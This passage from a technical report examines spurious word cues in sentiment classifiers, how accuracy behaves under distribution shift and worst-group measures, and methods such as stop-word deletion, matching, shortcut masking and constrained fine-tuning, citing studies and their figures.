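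The procedure probably would not have tested such words because of its selection rules. It requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5 between the pattern and the label, but a word that appears in 230 reviews with one label and 170 with the other, among many thousands of reviews, has an odds ratio of about 1.36. It also excludes patterns that occur in more than 90% of the texts with the associated label, which would probably rule out "the" in IMDB reviews. It would therefore miss most of the many weak cues that could add up in a bag-of-words classifier.

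Even for opinion words, a small change in BERT's output doesn't show that they had little effect on it, because the rewritten review expresses the same opinion in other words. Suppose a bag-of-words classifier gives "terrible" a weight of −1.5 and "ruins" −1.3. Changing "the acting is terrible" to "the acting ruins every scene" then raises the score by only 0.2, although "terrible" had a large effect. The test shows that BERT gives similar outputs for two ways of expressing the same opinion, as a good classifier should.

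An edit also changes the probability less when the classifier is already sure about a review. If the edit lowers the review's score from 5.0 to 4.3, the probability falls from 99.33% to 98.66%. This drop of 0.67 percentage points is the same as the average for IMDB, but the score has changed by 0.7, the weight of "honestly" in the examples above, which is enough to change the label of a review close to the decision boundary. How likely this explanation is depends on BERT's average confidence on the tested reviews, and the effect would be easier to see in the change of score than in the change of probability.

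It is also less certain that the rewritten reviews kept their sentiment than that the rewritten texts in the other tasks kept their labels. A person checked 100 rewritten sentence pairs and online comments and found that 94 had kept their label. For the reviews, the check relied on the language model.

*UNMASK* then tried to make an IMDB classifier ignore the eight patterns anyway. DFR retrains only BERT's last layer, on reviews balanced so that each pattern appears equally often with both labels. SCER adds a penalty during training. LEACE deletes the information about the patterns from BERT's internal representation. Accuracies are in percent:

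| Method | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.1 | 87.8 | 91.4 | 79.0 |
| DFR | 91.9 | 89.0 | 90.7 | 75.3 |
| SCER | 92.0 | 87.6 | 91.8 | 80.1 |
| LEACE | 72.2 | 84.2 | 79.9 | 62.8 |

DFR and SCER made little difference on IMDB and had mixed effects elsewhere. DFR's gain on SST-2 is ten more sentences classified correctly, if the test used the usual validation set of 872. LEACE lowered accuracy on IMDB by 20 points because the information it deleted was largely the sentiment itself. This is expected if the patterns are opinion words, and it is little evidence of how a classifier would perform if it could no longer use function words.

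### What each edit can isolate

The effect of an edit on a linear classifier makes the differences between the designs clear. Here w is the weight of a filler word and k is the number of copies that the experimenter adds or deletes:

| Edit | Correct label | Change in score | What a wrong prediction can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the opinion | Reversed | Weights of the new words minus those of the old | Spurious cues, untouched opinion words or unfamiliar new words |
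| Remove an opinion word and rephrase | Same | Weights of the new words minus those of the old | The classifier treats two wordings of one opinion differently |
| Delete a filler word | Same | −kw | The classifier relied on the filler word |
| Inject a filler word | Same | +kw | The classifier reacts to the added filler word |

For a classifier that uses raw counts, deleting a filler word and injecting it measure the same weight. Injection can use every review but may put the word where nobody would write it. Deletion is limited to reviews that already contain the word, in places their writers chose, so it measures how often the word changes predictions in practice.

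Deletion is the better test for function words because most reviews already contain them many times. Deleting them makes the text ungrammatical, which could itself affect a neural network's predictions, so experimenters would need to delete an equally common word that leans toward neither sentiment as a control.

Deletion could also help explain the results on reversed reviews. An experimenter could remove the function and filler words that don't affect the opinion from each of the 488 test pairs, then measure accuracy on both versions again without retraining the classifier. Most of the support vector machine's 29-point fall would disappear if it came mostly from those words, but would remain if it came from praise and criticism that the edits left unchanged, as in the review of the superb cast.

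## What a fall in accuracy on shifted data shows

Edited reviews let an experimenter control what changes between two tests. A more common check of reliability is to test a classifier on unedited reviews from another source. For example, an experimenter might train it on film reviews and measure how far its accuracy falls on hotel reviews. The two sets of reviews differ in many ways, so a spurious cue that has stopped working is only one possible reason for the fall.

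A cue can lower accuracy on a new source even though the classifier stays the same. Suppose a classifier has learned to treat "honestly" as positive. The cue then agrees with the label in positive reviews that contain the word and conflicts with it in negative ones. Among all reviews that contain it,

accuracy = s × A + (1 − s) × C

where s is the share of reviews in which the cue agrees with the label, A is the accuracy on those reviews and C is the accuracy on the rest. With A at 95% and C at 70%, the result depends heavily on s:

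| Share that agrees (s) | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 70 | 82.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 70 | 75.0% |

Only the mix of reviews differs between the rows. Each 10-point drop in s lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, a tenth of the difference between A and C.

The equation is true of any single test set, but it predicts accuracy on another one only if A and C stay the same, and they often won't. If s is 0.5, A is 88% and C is 64% on the new source, accuracy is 76%, 14 points below the original 90%. With the old A and C it would have been 82.5%, so the changed mix accounts for 7.5 points of the fall and lower accuracy within the two groups accounts for the other 6.5.

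A single natural filler word can't lower accuracy nearly this much. If 57.5% of reviews containing "honestly" are positive in the training source and 42.5% are in the new one, a classifier with the same 25-point difference between A and C loses 3.75 points on those reviews. If 2% of reviews contain the word, overall accuracy falls by less than 0.1 points. Stop words occur in nearly every review, so together they could lower accuracy more. On IMDB, Liusie and colleagues' stop-word score matched the correct label 64.3% of the time. If it matched only half the time on another source, the classifier with the 25-point difference would lose 3.6 points.

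A difference between A and C doesn't prove that the classifier uses the cue, either. Favourable reviews that contain "not" often have phrases like "not bad", and a classifier that counts words will be less accurate on those reviews because of "bad", whatever weight it gives to "not".

### Other causes and their controls

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a correlation shift, spurious correlations from the training data weaken or reverse. In a diversity shift, the new texts come from a region of the possible inputs that the training data didn't cover, but the process that produces the data stays the same. A move from film reviews to hotel reviews usually involves both, as well as differences in how people chose and labelled the reviews.

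| Cause of a fall | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A spurious cue agrees with the label less often | On the new site, "honestly" mostly introduces complaints | Insert the word and a matched placebo into reviews from both sources, and measure s in both |
| Unseen vocabulary | "Laggy" never occurs in the film reviews | Train a second classifier on the new source |
| Words that change polarity | "Long" is good for a battery life and bad for a queue | Train a second classifier on the new source |
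| Class balance | The new source has six positive reviews for every negative one | Reweight the results to the old balance |
| Labelling rules | One source counts three stars as positive | Have people label samples from both sources by the same rule |
| Harder texts | One-line jokes replace full reviews | Measure human accuracy on both sources |

Reweighting is the easiest control. If a classifier gets 90% of positive reviews and 80% of negative ones right, its accuracy is 85% on a balanced test set and 88.6% on one with six positive reviews for every negative one. Weighting the two classes equally, by averaging the two rates, gives 85% in both cases. This assumes that each class is equally hard in both test sets.

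Human accuracy on the shifted data helps show whether a classifier's accuracy fell because the classifier is weak or because the new texts are hard for anyone to label. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) made this comparison for systems that answer questions about a passage. The researchers built new test sets from several kinds of text, including New York Times articles. They used the same procedure and pool of crowd workers as the original, which rules out a change in how people wrote and checked the questions. One system lost nearly 10 points of F1 on the newspaper articles. Humans scored well above the systems on all the shifted sets, so unanswerable questions can't explain the whole fall.

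Training a classifier on the new source shows how accurate the same method can be there once it has seen the right vocabulary. This is the most informative single control, but the comparison is slightly unfair because the new classifier can also learn the new source's own spurious cues. If hotel guests who write "we" are mostly unhappy, a classifier trained on hotel reviews will gain accuracy from that word. The two classifiers also need similar amounts of training text.

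The injection test is the only one of these controls that measures reliance on a particular word. If "honestly" flips more predictions than the placebo by the same margin on hotel and film reviews, the classifier relies on it to a similar extent in both. Whether that reliance hurts accuracy depends on s. In the planted-word experiments with "honestly", the aligned and reversed reviews were otherwise the same, so none of the other causes could have contributed to the fall in accuracy.

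### Film reviews from two sources

Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, studied how classifiers carry over between reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. They collected 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews of each, and found a measure of similarity between two kinds of review that tracked how well a classifier could adapt from one to the other. A thesis, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), gives results for two later systems on the same four product types, with training on three and testing on the fourth:

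| System | DVDs | Electronics | Kitchen | Books | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks for each product type, plus a general one | 77.9 | 80.9 | 80.9 | 77.1 | 79.2 |
| Mixture of experts | 87.7 | 89.5 | 90.5 | 87.9 | 88.9 |

Both systems did worst on books and DVDs. Opinions about books and films may be harder to recognise, or kitchen goods and electronics may have more in common with the other products. The figures fit either explanation, because there is no classifier trained on the fourth product type for comparison.

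Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained classifiers on IMDb's long amateur reviews and on SST-2's short sentences by critics, and tested each on both. Their design therefore includes the missing control. They also included a bag-of-words model. Accuracies are in percent:

| Classifier | IMDb, trained on IMDb | IMDb, trained on SST-2 | SST-2, trained on SST-2 | SST-2, trained on IMDb |
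|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 85.9 | 73.9 | 80.6 | 78.3 |
| LSTM with ready-made word vectors | 89.9 | 78.0 | 87.5 | 63.7 |
| BERT Base | 91.8 | 87.5 | 91.9 | 87.6 |
| RoBERTa | 94.3 | 92.8 | 95.6 | 91.0 |

The bag-of-words model trained on IMDb falls from 85.9% on IMDb to 78.3% on SST-2, a loss of 7.6 points. A bag-of-words model trained on SST-2 reaches only 80.6% on SST-2, so 5.3 points of the loss arise because the method is less accurate on SST-2 even when trained on it. The other 2.3 points come from training on the wrong source. In the opposite direction, the model trained on SST-2 falls 6.7 points, from 80.6% on SST-2 to 73.9% on IMDb. That fall understates the effect of training on the wrong source, which is 12.0 points, because the model trained on IMDb reaches 85.9% on the same reviews.

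Averaging the two directions cancels out differences in difficulty between the sources, because a harder source makes the drop in accuracy larger in one direction and smaller in the other. The bag of words loses about 7.2 points on average, BERT Base 4.3 and RoBERTa 3.1. So the main conclusion of Hendrycks and colleagues, that pretrained networks lose less accuracy on new sources, still holds after averaging. This doesn't show that pretrained networks ignore spurious cues, since pretraining also gives them a larger vocabulary.

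The same study trained classifiers on Yelp reviews of American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants. The accuracy of a bag-of-words classifier trained on American restaurants fell from 87.2% on that cuisine to 82.4% on Chinese restaurants. One trained on Chinese restaurants scored 82.2% on them, so training on American restaurants instead did not reduce accuracy. Training on Chinese restaurants and testing on another cuisine raised accuracy in several cases, for example to 84.6% on Italian restaurants. The first classifier's accuracy therefore probably fell because reviews of Chinese restaurants were harder to classify, rather than because it relied on words like "burger".

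### When accuracy hardly falls

A classifier can also keep its accuracy on a new source and still have learned the wrong things. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 texts from one of four sources and tested it on 3,000 from each. The results are F1 scores times 100, averaged over eight training runs:

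| Trained on | Tested on | Score on its own source | Score on the new source | Score of BERT trained on the new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Amazon | 91.3 | 91.3 | 93.8 |
| IMDb | Hotel reviews | 91.3 | 84.1 | 96.3 |
| IMDb | Tweets | 91.3 | 69.0 | 82.6 |
| Tweets | Hotel reviews | 82.6 | 89.5 | 96.3 |

BERT's accuracy does not fall when it is trained on IMDb reviews and tested on Amazon reviews, but it is still 2.5 points lower than it would be after training on Amazon reviews. In the last row, BERT trained on tweets scores 6.9 points higher on hotel reviews than on tweets, but a BERT trained on hotel reviews scores 6.8 points higher still. The hotel reviews are easier to classify, which more than makes up for whatever the tweet-trained model failed to learn.

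A classifier may rely on a spurious cue even if it matches one trained on the new source, because the cue may work equally well there. IMDb and SST-2 both consist of film reviews, so a classifier can use "Spielberg" as a cue on either. In the equation, s stays at 0.8, accuracy stays at 90%, and the classifier still misclassifies 30% of the reviews where the cue conflicts with the label. Two cues can also offset each other if one works better on the new source and the other worse.

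Harkare and colleagues suspected that words specific to one source cause the falls in accuracy. To check, they estimated how much each word influenced the classifier and measured how much these influences differed between the two sources in each pair. If they were right, larger differences should have gone with larger falls. Across the 12 pairs, the correlation was at most 0.21, and it was close to zero for two other versions of the measure. This is weak evidence against their suspicion, because 12 pairs are few and one version compared only words that occur in both sources, which leaves out most of the words they suspected. They also used the absolute difference in accuracy, so the 6.9-point rise from tweets to hotel reviews counts the same as a fall of that size.

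### Test sets chosen to be difficult

Falls between ordinary review collections are often small for pretrained networks, which led Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, to build a harder benchmark, BOSS. For sentiment, they fine-tuned T5-large, a pretrained network from Google, on Amazon reviews labelled positive, neutral or negative. They then tested it on six other collections. They also measured how similar each collection is to the Amazon reviews by averaging numerical representations of the texts' meanings, with 100 for identical averages:

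| Test set | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100 | 90.9 |
| DSC, product reviews | 86.0 | 95.6 |
| DynaSent, sentences that fooled other models | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| Yelp | 49.2 | 89.3 |
| IMDb | 36.7 | 92.7 |
| SST, sentences from film reviews | 33.7 | 75.2 |
| SemEval, tweets | 24.7 | 49.9 |

DynaSent is more similar to Amazon than Yelp is, but T5's accuracy on DynaSent is barely half its accuracy on Yelp. The way DynaSent was made explains this better than its subject matter does. According to *Emotions are Subtle* (2021), its makers used a RoBERTa classifier to find difficult sentences in existing collections, then asked crowd workers to write new ones that an improved classifier would get wrong. Other people checked the labels. A fall in accuracy on such sentences may involve spurious cues, since using the words a classifier relies on in misleading ways is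 a good method of causing errors, but mixed opinions and unusual phrasing would also work.

T5 scored above 90.9% on DSC and IMDb because they contain no neutral reviews, which are usually the hardest class. The higher scores therefore don't show that T5 handles film reviews better than the product reviews it was trained on.

Yuan and colleagues put DynaSent, SemEval and SST into the benchmark partly because T5 lost so much accuracy on them. T5 averages 57.5% on these three and 75.0% on the other six collections. A benchmark built from the hardest sets is good for comparing classifiers because it leaves room for improvement, but it would badly exaggerate the loss a company should expect when it moves its classifier to an ordinary new source.

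Yuan and colleagues also tested large language models. GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted without examples, got 74.5% of DynaSent and 68.3% of SemEval right, against 85.6% of Amazon. Much of DynaSent and SemEval can therefore be classified correctly, and on DynaSent a classifier can score at least 27 points higher than T5. On SST, GPT-3.5-turbo and T5 are less than 2 points apart, so T5's fall of 16 points there may mostly reflect harder sentences. These comparisons assume that GPT-3.5-turbo had not been trained on the test sets, which Yuan and colleagues could not confirm.

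Recent comparisons that include a bag-of-words model are scarce. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) reports these average accuracies over several domains, where GeoOLID is a collection of texts labelled offensive or not:

| Model | Amazon reviews | GeoOLID |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model on TF-IDF word counts | 57.4% | 79.0% |
| RoBERTa | 73.0% | 87.8% |
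| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.5% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.1% | 78.2% |

On the reviews, the linear model is 16 to 18 points behind the two language models. Words like "the" and "of" can't have misled it, because the researchers had removed stop words from its input. That fits the view that a bag of words does badly on reviews mostly because of what it can't represent. However, these averages don't show how much accuracy each model lost by changing domain, and on offensive language the linear model kept up with both language models.

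### When in-distribution and shifted accuracy rise together

Classifiers that are more accurate on in-distribution data are usually more accurate on shifted data as well. Yuan and colleagues varied the size of their networks, the length of training, the amount of data and the number of parameters they trained. For all three sentiment shifts, accuracy on the new texts rose roughly linearly with accuracy on Amazon reviews. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) found a similar trend across many question-answering systems and 15 shifted datasets.

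This seems to conflict with the warning that in-distribution accuracy can't expose spurious cues, but the equation allows for both. Start with the classifier from the first example and compare two others that improve on its in-distribution accuracy:

| Classifier | A | C | In-distribution accuracy (s = 0.8) | Shifted accuracy (s = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 70% | 90.0% | 75.0% |
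| Understands the opinions better | 97% | 80% | 93.6% | 83.4% |
| Follows the cue more closely | 98% | 62% | 90.8% | 69.2% |

If classifiers improve mostly by understanding the opinions better, benchmark accuracy and accuracy on shifted data rise together, even though the improved classifier still does 17 points worse when the cue conflicts with the label. A rise in both therefore means that researchers have mostly improved how classifiers understand opinions, but it isn't evidence that any of these classifiers ignores spurious cues.

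For sentiment classifiers, accuracy on shifted data rises by less than one point for each point gained in-distribution, so the gap grows as classifiers improve. In an invented example, a classifier improves from 80% to 90% in-distribution and from 60% to 65% on shifted data, so the gap widens from 20 to 25 points although the classifier is better on both. A training method can therefore shrink the gap just by making the classifier worse. A better test is to compare a classifier's accuracy on shifted data with that of others that have the same in-distribution accuracy. In the question-answering study, methods meant to improve robustness did no better than other methods on this test.

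The trend doesn't hold in some cases. Yuan and colleagues found that as networks improved on one set of sentence pairs, their accuracy on a harder set first fell and then rose. They suggest that middling networks learn to rely on words the two sentences share, while better networks learn not to. For toxic comments, accuracy on texts that a program had altered to fool a classifier fell steadily as accuracy on ordinary comments rose. Yuan and colleagues also attribute this fall to spurious cues, which is plausible, but they didn't measure the use of any particular cue.

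Sentiment classifiers also show exceptions, mostly when different kinds of network are compared. In Hendrycks and colleagues' film-review results, the LSTM beat the bag of words by 4 points on IMDb but trailed it by almost 15 on SST-2. Harkare and colleagues found that RoBERTa trained on IMDb outscored BERT by 2 points on IMDb but trailed it by nearly 7 on tweets. They take this as a sign that the stronger network exploits more shortcuts. But when the two were trained on hotel reviews, RoBERTa did better on tweets, so the explanation doesn't hold for every training source.

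### Sampling error and worst groups

Some reported falls are too small to interpret. For an accuracy p measured on n reviews, the usual 95% margin is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

An accuracy of 80% on 2,000 reviews has a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way. The difference between two such accuracies on separate test sets has a margin of 2.5 points, so a fall of 2 points may be due to chance. Nearly all the restaurant accuracies in the study by Hendrycks and colleagues are multiples of 0.2, which suggests about 500 test reviews per cuisine and a margin of roughly 3 to 5 points for the differences, depending on the accuracy. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) uses 20,000 Amazon reviews to test classifiers trained on SST-2 and on tweets, which reduces the margin at 80% accuracy to about 0.6 points. Its design also fixes every prediction before anyone looks at the Amazon labels,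 so nobody can tune the classifiers to the new source.

The margin covers only the choice of test reviews. Fine-tuning the same network again from a different random start can change the result by more. In the study by Harkare and colleagues, one training method's scores on tweets had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across eight runs, while sampling 3,000 tweets contributes less than 1 point.

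Even on a large test set, an average can hide poor results on a small group. *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) studied classifiers that detect moral themes in social media posts. When classifiers were trained and tested on the same site, the F1 score for posts about loyalty was about 0.57 on Twitter and 0.41 on Reddit. It fell to 0.06 when a classifier trained on Twitter was tested on Reddit. The classifiers still recognised posts with no moral content, by far the most common kind, so an average weighted by the number of posts would have been much higher.

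Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among groups defined beforehand. For a spurious cue, the natural groups are the reviews where the cue agrees with the label and those where it conflicts. In the first example, worst-group accuracy is C, or 70%, whether s is 0.8 or 0.2. As long as A and C stay the same, changing the mix of the two groups cannot push overall accuracy below 70%.

Someone has to choose the groups, so a cue that nobody thought of won't have one. Eisenstein notes that worst-group measures in general test for particular kinds of invariance, against shifts that researchers already know about, and so depend on knowledge of the task. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes a collection of online comments grouped by the gender or race that a comment mentions, and a version of the Amazon reviews that puts different reviewers in the training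 and test data. Splitting by reviewer would stop a classifier from scoring better on the test data by learning a prolific customer's favorite phrases.

Accuracy measured on a small group of reviews also has a wide margin of error. At 70% accuracy, the margin for a group of 100 reviews is 9 points. Picking the lowest-scoring of many groups biases the estimate downward. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80% on each of 20 groups of 100 reviews, the lowest score will still be only about 73% on average. Researchers can avoid this bias by identifying the worst group on one set of reviews and measuring its accuracy on another.

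A claim that a sentiment classifier is reliable should therefore give its average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy and its accuracy under named shifts. A hotel chain would learn much more from these figures than from the average alone. Suppose the classifier in the first example was tested on 2,000 reviews that all contained the cue. Its makers could report 90% accuracy on average (±1.3 points) and 70% on the 400 reviews where the cue conflicts with the label (±4.5 points). They could add that it correctly classifies 76% of hotel reviews from another website, and that the same kind of classifier gets, say, 85% of them right after training on that website.

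## Whether removing the cues makes a classifier more reliable

If a spurious cue causes some of a classifier's errors, training the same classifier without the cue should remove those errors. Accuracy should rise on reviews where the cue conflicts with the label and fall on reviews where the cue agrees with it, so an experimenter needs to measure accuracy on the two groups separately.

Deleting a word doesn't necessarily remove the cue. Logistic regression learns its weights jointly, so if an experimenter deletes "Spielberg" and retrains, much of its weight can shift to "Steven", which occurs in many of the same reviews. When a deletion changes nothing, the word may have had no weight to begin with, or its weight may have moved to a substitute. Injecting the word into test reviews and running the original classifier on them can distinguish these cases, because the output won't change if the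 word had no weight.

### Deleting stop words

The simplest approach is to delete every word on a stop list before training. This requires no knowledge of which words lean positive or negative, but it leaves in spurious cues such as "Spielberg" and "honestly", and it usually deletes "not". Suppose "not" has a weight of −1.1 and "good" has a weight of +0.9. "Not good" then scores −0.2, but with "not" deleted it scores +0.9.

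Negation words are very useful to a classifier that can interpret them correctly. *Determining Negation Scope and Strength* compared several ways of handling negation in sentences from film reviews. The best method treated the two words after a negation word as negated, which raised accuracy by 5.5% compared with ignoring negation. A bag-of-words classifier benefits less from negation words because it can't tell which word "not" applies to.

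The effect of deleting stop words on accuracy varies between studies. In *Sentiment Analysis of Yelp Reviews* (2020), removing NLTK's 179 stop words lowered performance. *Curating Stopwords in Marathi* (2024) reports a small rise, from 83.11% to 83.68%, for a pretrained model that classifies sentiment in Marathi. *Is preprocessing of text really worth your time for online comment classification?* (2018) cites tests on five Twitter datasets in which deletion had minimal effect, while *Best Preprocessing Techniques for Sentiment Analysis* (2026) cites an experiment in which it helped naive Bayes on tweets.

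*The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025) describes a study, based on six Twitter datasets, that favoured deleting rare words instead. Deleting rare words would remove some accidental cues, such as an actor's name that appears in only one review, but it would leave function words in place.

The most thorough search for a useful stop list, reported in *Stop Removing Stopwords*, used court opinions. Removing the words on any of three common lists lowered scores in every test. The search tested every candidate word and took more than 400 hours of computation, but found no list that measurably improved scores on held-out opinions. On one of the two tasks, an F1 improvement of less than about 0.015 could have gone unnoticed.

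Researchers would need a shifted test set to find out whether deleting spurious cues makes a classifier more reliable, because the cues still improve accuracy on held-out texts from the training source. They would also need a deletion list that leaves out "not", "but" and similar words.

### Wang and Culotta's word classifier

Wang and Culotta deleted individual words from a bag-of-words logistic regression. Their data included 10,662 film-review snippets and 20,232 sentences from reviews in Amazon's Kindle Store. Each Kindle sentence had the same label as its whole review, and that label was right for 484 of the 500 sentences they checked.

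To decide which heavily weighted words were spurious, they used matching, a statistical method that compares each case with the most similar case that lacks the supposed cause. For every sentence containing a word, they looked at up to five words on either side and searched for the most similar context around a different word. BERT's internal representations supplied the measure of similarity. With positive sentences labelled +1 and negative ones −1,

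effect of a word = average of (label of its sentence − label of the matched sentence)

In one example, a positive sentence beginning "it's refreshing to see a movie that" is matched with a negative one beginning "it's rare to see a movie that". This pair contributes +2 to the average for "refreshing". A sentence about "the direction of Spielberg" is matched with one about "the direction of Kevin", and both are positive, so that pair contributes zero.

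The method is meant to isolate the effect of one word, but the matched sentences usually differ in other ways. They are matched only on nearby words, while each label applies to a whole sentence. The sentence with "rare" may be negative because of how it ends.

Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second logistic regression, the word classifier, to combine the estimated effect with other information, such as the word's original weight and the closeness of its matches. For the film data, average match closeness had a coefficient of 1.3, compared with 0.8 for the estimated effect, with all features on the same scale. Genuine words tended to have closer matches.

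The word classifier was measured by its AUC, which here is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| | Film snippets | Kindle reviews | Toxic comments | Toxic tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words labelled spurious by hand | 90 | 119 | 40 | 72 |
| Words labelled genuine by hand | 174 | 100 | 73 | 45 |
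| AUC, trained on words from the same data | 0.776 | 0.657 | 0.823 | 0.686 |
| AUC, trained on words from the related dataset | 0.741 | 0.699 | 0.726 | 0.744 |

An AUC of 0.776 means that the word classifier ranks about 22% of such pairs in the wrong order, so deleting words in the order it ranks them will also remove some genuine ones. In the last row, a classifier trained on labelled film words worked about as well on Kindle words as one trained on Kindle words, so people may not have to label words again for every kind of product.

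Wang and Culotta then deleted words from the sentiment classifier, starting with those most likely to be spurious. They tested the classifier on sentences where a spurious word misleads it, such as negative ones containing "Spielberg", and on sentences where a spurious word helps. AUC here is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive sentence higher than a random negative one.

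AUC rose on sentences where the cues mislead, by up to 20 points for the film snippets and up to 30 for the Kindle sentences. It fell by about 20 points in both datasets on sentences where the cues help. AUC for all these sentences together gradually declined because the test set contained more sentences where the cues help.

In a linear model, part of this trade-off follows automatically from deleting weights. Unless other weights compensate, deleting a positive weight for "Spielberg" lowers the score of every sentence with the name, which helps the model classify the selected negative sentences correctly. The comparison with deleting heavily weighted words in random order is more informative. The word classifier's order did substantially better on the film sentences where cues mislead, so it mattered which words were deleted.

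The researchers also tried keeping only words from a ready-made list of about 7,800 sentiment words. This scored 0.05 to 0.2 lower than their method, partly because the list lacked words like "typo", which is a complaint in a book review.

This is the most direct evidence that deleting spurious words from a bag-of-words classifier reduces the errors they cause. But the test sentences came from the same collections as the training sentences, so the experiment involved no natural shift. The candidates were also limited to words with large weights, so the result may not apply to function words.

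### Finding shortcut words automatically

In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), Wang, Sridhar and colleagues tried to find spurious cue words with less human labelling and tested the result on data from other sources. They used BERT, which has no single weight for each word, so they started from its attention scores. These show how strongly the network draws on each word when forming its summary of a text.

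The procedure first lists the words with high average attention, then compares two collections and keeps the words that are important in only one. This removes words like "great", which should matter everywhere, and keeps words like "Spielberg", which shouldn't matter in restaurant reviews. A genuine sentiment word like "delicious" would also pass that test, so the last step replaces each remaining word with synonyms and keeps those whose replacement changes accuracy the most. In one example, changing "bread" to "loaf" in a complaint about a kitchen product turned the prediction from negative to positive.

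Three paid annotators judged whether each selected word determined the sentiment of sentences containing it. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that they judged to be spurious:

| Collection | After attention scores | After comparing collections | After trying synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

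Each step helped or did no harm, but two thirds of the final list for SST-2 were still words that the annotators considered genuine. Their judgements are also open to dispute, since they accepted "cannot" as a shortcut on Yelp even though it can reverse an opinion.

Wang and colleagues masked only the words that annotators had confirmed, so the method doesn't need a known cue in advance but does need a second collection and some human checking. They then measured accuracy on other sources, in percent:

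| Trained on | Tested on | No masking | Masked in testing | Masked in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Kitchen | 87.43 | 87.50 | 87.72 |
| SST-2 | Electronics | 84.30 | 83.96 | 84.13 |
| Kitchen | SST-2 | 71.45 | 71.56 | 72.82 |
| Kitchen | Electronics | 98.22 | 98.07 | 98.60 |
| Electronics | SST-2 | 73.05 | 72.94 | 74.08 |
| Electronics | Kitchen | 98.79 | 98.77 | 98.79 |

The effects under these natural shifts are small. The largest gain, 1.37 points, amounts to 12 more correct answers if the test used the usual 872 sentences from SST-2. Retraining the same network from another random start could easily change the score by that much.

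Masking the words only in the test reviews changed almost nothing. This is expected for cues like "Cuisinart", a kitchen appliance brand, which can't mislead a classifier on film reviews that never mention it. If masking in training really helped, it probably did so by making BERT learn more from the remaining words.

Even on kitchen reviews that contained the shortcut words, BERT's accuracy was 99.15% both before and after it was retrained with those words masked. The retrained model corrected some of the original mistakes, so it must have made about as many new ones.

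### Keeping a network close to its pretrained state

Another approach restricts what fine-tuning can change instead of editing the texts. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a pretrained network has not yet been trained on the sentiment labels, so it can't have learned the cues that predict them in a particular training set.

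They planted cues by filtering Amazon reviews until "book" occurred only in positive ones and "movie" only in negative ones. They then looked at which words RoBERTa represented most similarly to these two before and after fine-tuning, and found that it had come to represent both nouns much like opinion words. Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards they included "flawed", "disappointing" and "wasted", while "book" had moved close to "perfect" and "remarkable".

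To detect this, the researchers took a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning and measured how much their average predicted sentiment changed. "Movie" scored 67.4 after training on the filtered reviews but 0.09 after training on unfiltered ones. "Film", which they had not correlated with either label, scored 0.03 in both cases.

They tested several restrictions. The last column below gives accuracy on unfiltered reviews that contain "book" or "movie", where the planted link no longer holds:

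| Training method | Filtered reviews (%) | Unfiltered reviews with a cue word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7 | 53.3 |
| Train only the final classification layer | 89.5 | 77.3 |
| Penalise changes in word representations | 92.9 | 85.7 |
| Penalise changes in the network's parameters | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| Freeze the network and train added prompt vectors | 94.2 | 92.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unfiltered data | 94.8 | 95.6 |

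The best restriction recovered most of the lost accuracy and reduced accuracy on the filtered reviews by only 1.5 points. All of these methods can be used without knowing the cue, but the penalty's strength is harder to set when the cue is unknown, because accuracy on the filtered reviews doesn't indicate which setting best prevents the network from learning it.

Chew and colleagues tested only detection for natural cues. Annotators agreed that 53% of the top 50 words flagged in SST-2 were spurious, and 40% in the Amazon reviews. The words they confirmed as spurious in SST-2 include "not", which a sentiment classifier has to use. The experiment therefore shows that the restrictions can stop a network from learning a very strong planted cue, but not that they would improve accuracy on hotel reviews or tweets.

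The approach has no direct equivalent for an ordinary bag-of-words classifier. The classifier's weights all start at zero, so keeping them close to their starting values only makes it learn less about both sentiment words like "wonderful" and spurious cues like "Spielberg".

### Attribution-guided masking

Harkare and colleagues tested their method on natural shifts and also assumed no knowledge of the cue. During fine-tuning, attribution-guided masking estimates each word's influence on the loss, flags the words in the top quarter of each text, and adds a penalty:

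penalty = 0.1 × average squared influence of the flagged words

An optional second part replaces the flagged words with others that fit the context and trains the network to represent both versions alike.

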